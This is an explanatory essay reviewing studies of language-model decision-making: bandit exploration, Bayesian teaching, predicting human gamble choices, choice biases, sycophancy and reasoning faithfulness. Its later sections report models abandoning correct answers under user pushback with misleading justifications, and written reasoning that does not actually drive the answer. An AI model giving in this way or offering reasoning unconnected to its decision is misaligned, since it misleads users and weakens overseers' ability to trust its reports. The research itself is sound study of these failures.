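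For comparison they used the upper-confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. It adds to each button's average payout so far a bonus that shrinks the more often the button has been pressed. UCB will therefore sometimes choose a button that paid badly on its only press over one that has paid fairly well ten times, because a single press gives little evidence of what a button usually pays.

The models, three sizes of Google's open Gemma 2 family, all stopped exploring too soon. With ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% of them on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. If the larger models had chosen which buttons to try at random, they would have missed the best one about 35% of the time. When they could not reason in writing, all three models tried about 25% of the buttons. After roughly ten presses, they mostly settled on the best button they had found.

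The smallest model also tended to repeat the most frequent action in its history, even if that action gave low rewards. When the team filled its history with repeats of one button, the model pressed that button up to 96% of the time, while the largest model did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues attribute this frequency bias to pretraining, which teaches a model to continue patterns in text.

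The team told the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. The model calculated the right button in 87% of cases, but after a correct calculation it pressed that button only 21% of the time. It mostly pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58% of the time in the detailed results, 64% in the introduction).

That is plainly a failure to follow instructions. It is less clear whether greed is irrational in this game. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, the two larger models lost less money than UCB, which uses many of its presses to explore. Schmied and colleagues call this an artefact of the short game, and UCB would presumably overtake the models in a longer one. But greed may still have been reasonable in the 50-press game the models played.

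The team then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning on the payouts, using an algorithm close to the one commonly used in RLHF. Each press, along with the reasoning that led to it, got credit for everything the model earned from then until the end of the game, so a press that had a small payout but revealed a better button could still get a high reward.

Both models' earnings ended up closer to those of a player who always knows the best button. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons than before, although at 10,000 updates it had explored less. When its history contained only a few repeats, it copied the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still copied too often when there were many repeats. At noughts and crosses, its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win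 and −1 a loss, and it learned to draw against a near-perfect opponent.

Schmied and colleagues also say that training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. But their figures for that gap come from the 27-billion-parameter model, and they trained only the two smaller models, so the figures can't confirm the claim.

Three other changes helped. Giving the model an extra point for each untried button it pressed during training raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%. Supervised training on games played by UCB brought the smallest model about level with UCB, whereas reinforcement learning on payouts only narrowed the difference. Forcing the models to try every button once, without any training, brought the largest one close to UCB, so it could use the information well enough once it had it.

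### Copying a Bayesian's guesses

Imitation also worked for teaching models to update their beliefs. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models recommended flights to simulated users over five rounds. In each round the model picked one of three flights, which differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and then learned which one the user wanted. From these choices, the model had to infer the user's preferences, which differed across the 624 possible users.

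A program that follows Bayes' rule can do this exactly. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and, after each choice, raises the probability of those who would have chosen that way. Its accuracy on new sets of flights was 58% after one round and 81% after five, where guessing would give 33%. People improved from 39% to 47%, while most of the models barely improved. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, and GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%. The best model, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% to 58%.

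Models that had only been pretrained did not do meaningfully better, so post-training doesn't seem to cause the fault. Ordinary post-training hadn't fixed it either.

Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of supervised training on the flight task. In one, the model learned to copy an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted, even in the first round, when there was no way to know which flight that was. In the other, it learned to copy the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses. The table gives accuracy after the last round. None of the models had trained on hotels or shopping.

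| Task and training | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, original model | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Flights, copied correct answers | 61% | 62% | 53% |
| Flights, copied Bayesian guesses | 76% | 75% | 68% |
| Hotels, original model | 37% | 41% | 36% |
| Hotels, copied correct answers | 53% | 56% | 48% |
| Hotels, copied Bayesian guesses | 66% | 65% | 59% |
| Shopping, original model | 54% | 59% | 43% |
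| Shopping, copied correct answers | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| Shopping, copied Bayesian guesses | 73% | 70% | 69% |

Bayesian guesses teach a model better than right answers do, even though the guesses are sometimes wrong, because they depend only on the evidence so far. In the first round, the right answer also depends on facts about the user that the model hasn't seen, so a model trained on it is partly copying luck. With unlimited data, the luck should average out and both kinds of training should lead to the same recommendations, but with ten conversations per user, the Bayesian guesses are much less noisy. An outcome reward has the same weakness as training on right answers, because it rewards lucky guesses and good ones alike.

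The transfer is impressive but narrower than "probabilistic reasoning" suggests. The hotel and shopping tasks have the same form as the flight task, in which a user makes a series of choices and the model infers a preference. Nobody tested whether the trained models also stopped neglecting base rates, for example in a question about a medical test.

Real people were harder to predict, because their choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The original models did well with them from the first round, probably by predicting that people would choose cheap flights, but didn't improve in later rounds. The models that had copied the Bayesian program kept improving, and they predicted real people's choices better than the program itself did.

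No rater approved anything in this training. When the team replaced supervised training with DPO, as BayesDPO does, the results were similar.

### The same method aimed at human choices

A checkable reward need not be a rational one. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, used GRPO to reward a model for predicting how people choose between gambles. (This is Jian-Qiao Zhu, not the Zhu of the calibration study.) For each problem the model reasoned in writing and then stated what share of people would choose option B. Its reward was

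1 − |predicted share − actual share|

with a small bonus for putting the reasoning first and using the right format.

If 65 out of 100 people take the $20 in the urn problem, a model that predicts that 35% will choose the ticket gets the full reward of 1. A model that assumes everyone will maximise their winnings predicts 100% and gets 0.35. In a group of answers with an average reward of 0.80, GRPO would reinforce the first prediction with an advantage of 0.20 and discourage the second, which is the textbook answer, with an advantage of −0.45.

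The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 13,000 choice problems and tested it on 1,462 others. The model's mean squared error was 0.0148, so it typically missed the true share by about 12 percentage points. Supervised training on the same data did about as well, at 0.0144. A neural network built specially for these problems had reached 0.0113. The Psych-201 study found that reasoning models usually predict human behavior slightly worse than their base models do, but this experiment suggests that the usual training targets cause this, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

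The written reasoning changed along with the predictions. The model still compared the average value of the two options but referred more often to psychological factors and cognitive biases. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of an imaginary agent that always maximised expected value, the reasoning reflected that agent instead.

The model was learning to predict people's choices, so this doesn't show that it would make the same choices itself. But a trainer could use almost the same formula to reward it for choosing as people do.

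### Do reasoning models have fewer choice biases?

If training on checked answers made models more rational in general, reasoning models should be less biased than ordinary assistants on questions outside mathematics and programming. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* on six biases, including anchoring, framing and loss aversion. He took five questions on each bias from the management scenarios of Malberg and colleagues and ran them on models from four families, for a total of 12,350 runs. His score works like the bias score of Itzhak and colleagues.

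The reasoning models were no less biased. On a measure of bias that ignores the direction of the shift, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.275 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.249. The thinking version of Qwen3 scored 0.301 and the instruction-tuned version 0.287. GPT-5.1 scored 0.299 with reasoning switched on and 0.243 with it off. Across all four families, reasoning raised the score by 0.031, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

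More surprisingly, only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's, with an average score of 0.16. The score for framing was −0.34, so the models reacted to the wording about as people do, but in the opposite direction. The score for loss aversion was −0.59, though results varied so much across the five questions that the true figure could be close to zero.

Kraishan suggests that an agent maximising expected value would also score negatively for loss aversion on these questions. If he is right, that undermines his main measure, because a score that ignores direction would count correct arithmetic as bias. A reasoning model could then look worse by calculating better. The anchoring result doesn't have this problem. An arbitrary number shifted every model's estimate towards it, and more thinking didn't reduce the effect.

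The study also provides less evidence about training than its model pairs suggest. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Kraishan compared one model with its reasoning on and off, so the weights and training were the same. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1 wrote only about 117 tokens of reasoning per question. The DeepSeek and Qwen pairs are separately trained models that differ in more than RLVR.

Other results on anchoring conflict. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning models were less prone to anchoring, one of them on price negotiations. It also cites a third in which stronger GPT models remained anchored even when told to reason step by step or to ignore the number. I don't think results this mixed show that RLVR reduces choice biases in general.

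### Reasoning and sycophancy

The evidence on sycophancy is somewhat more favourable to reasoning. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, report that writing out the reasoning generally made models less sycophantic in their final answers. But the models sometimes still gave in to the user and justified it with calculation errors, contradictions or one-sided arguments. That may be worse for the user than giving in without a justification, because it gives them a reason to believe the wrong answer.

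*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) compared three older reasoning models with three non-reasoning models from the same companies. The models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine, and a user then contradicted each verdict. The reasoning models abandoned a correct verdict in 17.3% of cases and the others in 21.5%, but the difference was not significant. OpenAI's o3 did so more often than GPT-4.1 (18% against 13%), while the other two reasoning models did so less often than their counterparts.

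I would put little weight on these numbers. The models in each pair differ in far more than reasoning. The reported changes of verdict also imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points under pressure, but the paper gives 6.3. And the models were initially right only about 60% of the time, so switching would sometimes have been reasonable.

Checkpoints from a single training run are more informative. In the study by Yang and colleagues, RLVR hardly changed sycophancy in Tülu 3 and made Olmo 3 agree more with users' opinions. The final version of Tülu 3, which had been through RLVR, was one of the tuned models that gave in to bare objections in the study by Yao and colleagues. When the objection named another answer, most tuned models gave up high-confidence answers almost as often as low-confidence ones. A model that weighed evidence would give up its high-confidence answers less often. Neither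 study suggests that rewarding correct answers stops models from giving in.

### When the reasoning doesn't produce the answer

The lucky-colour answer to the urn question raises a wider problem, because people often treat a model's written reasoning as a record of how it decided, even though an outcome reward doesn't check whether the reasoning had anything to do with the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured whether the two were connected.

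They cut off the model's reasoning at each token in turn, made it answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. The average difference is the causal importance of the reasoning. If the final answer has a 95% probability before the reasoning starts and 95% at the end, the score is close to zero. If the probability starts at 10% and reaches 95% only in the last few lines, the score is high. For a second measure, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, with and without the original question. If the other model gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient by itself.

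Researchers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards correct answers, to train Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. They measured the causal importance of the model's reasoning (how much it affected the answer) and its sufficiency (whether it was enough to determine the answer). Causal importance fell on 19 kinds of puzzle and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures reliably improved only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On puzzles where both ended low, training the model to answer without any reasoning gave similar or better accuracy.

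A low score means that sensible reasoning is poor evidence of a sensible decision. The answer can still be correct and rational, since a model can solve an easy puzzle without working through the steps. In the bandit task, the largest Gemma model often calculated the right button but pressed another. Reasoning still helped in that task. When Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest model without written reasoning, it barely matched the untrained model with reasoning.

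Yu and colleagues found that a little supervised training on good examples of reasoning before RLVR raised both measures, and so did adding the measures to the reward, with no loss of accuracy. They tested small models on puzzles, so these remedies might not work as well for a large assistant giving financial advice.

### How much credit is left for RLHF

These experiments suggest that when a recent assistant makes good decisions, RLHF may not be the reason. Small models learned to explore more and to update their beliefs when trained with payouts, a bandit algorithm or a Bayesian program instead of human ratings. A 2026 assistant that handles the urn problem correctly may have learned to do so in the same way. But none of the studies trained one copy of a model on raters' choices and another on payoffs for the same bets, so they don't show how much RLHF would have achieved by itself.

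The training target seems to matter more than the algorithm. Supervised training gave similar results to DPO in Bayesian teaching and to GRPO on human choices about gambles. But changing the target from human choices to expected value changed what the model learned to say about a gamble. If raters reliably preferred the better bet, RLHF would probably teach the model to prefer it too.

RLHF may also have helped indirectly. GRPO can reinforce a good answer only if the model sometimes writes one, and a base model that replies to a question with more questions would seldom earn any reward. Zhu's team and Yu's team both started with models that already followed instructions. Instruction tuning can provide most of that ability, though, and the studies don't separate its effect from that of preference tuning.

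When a decision has no checkable answer, training still has to rely on judgment from raters, written principles or another model. A model could do very well on bandit problems and still advise an employee to keep quiet about fraud because raters found that advice responsible, and better scores on checkable problems wouldn't reveal this flaw.
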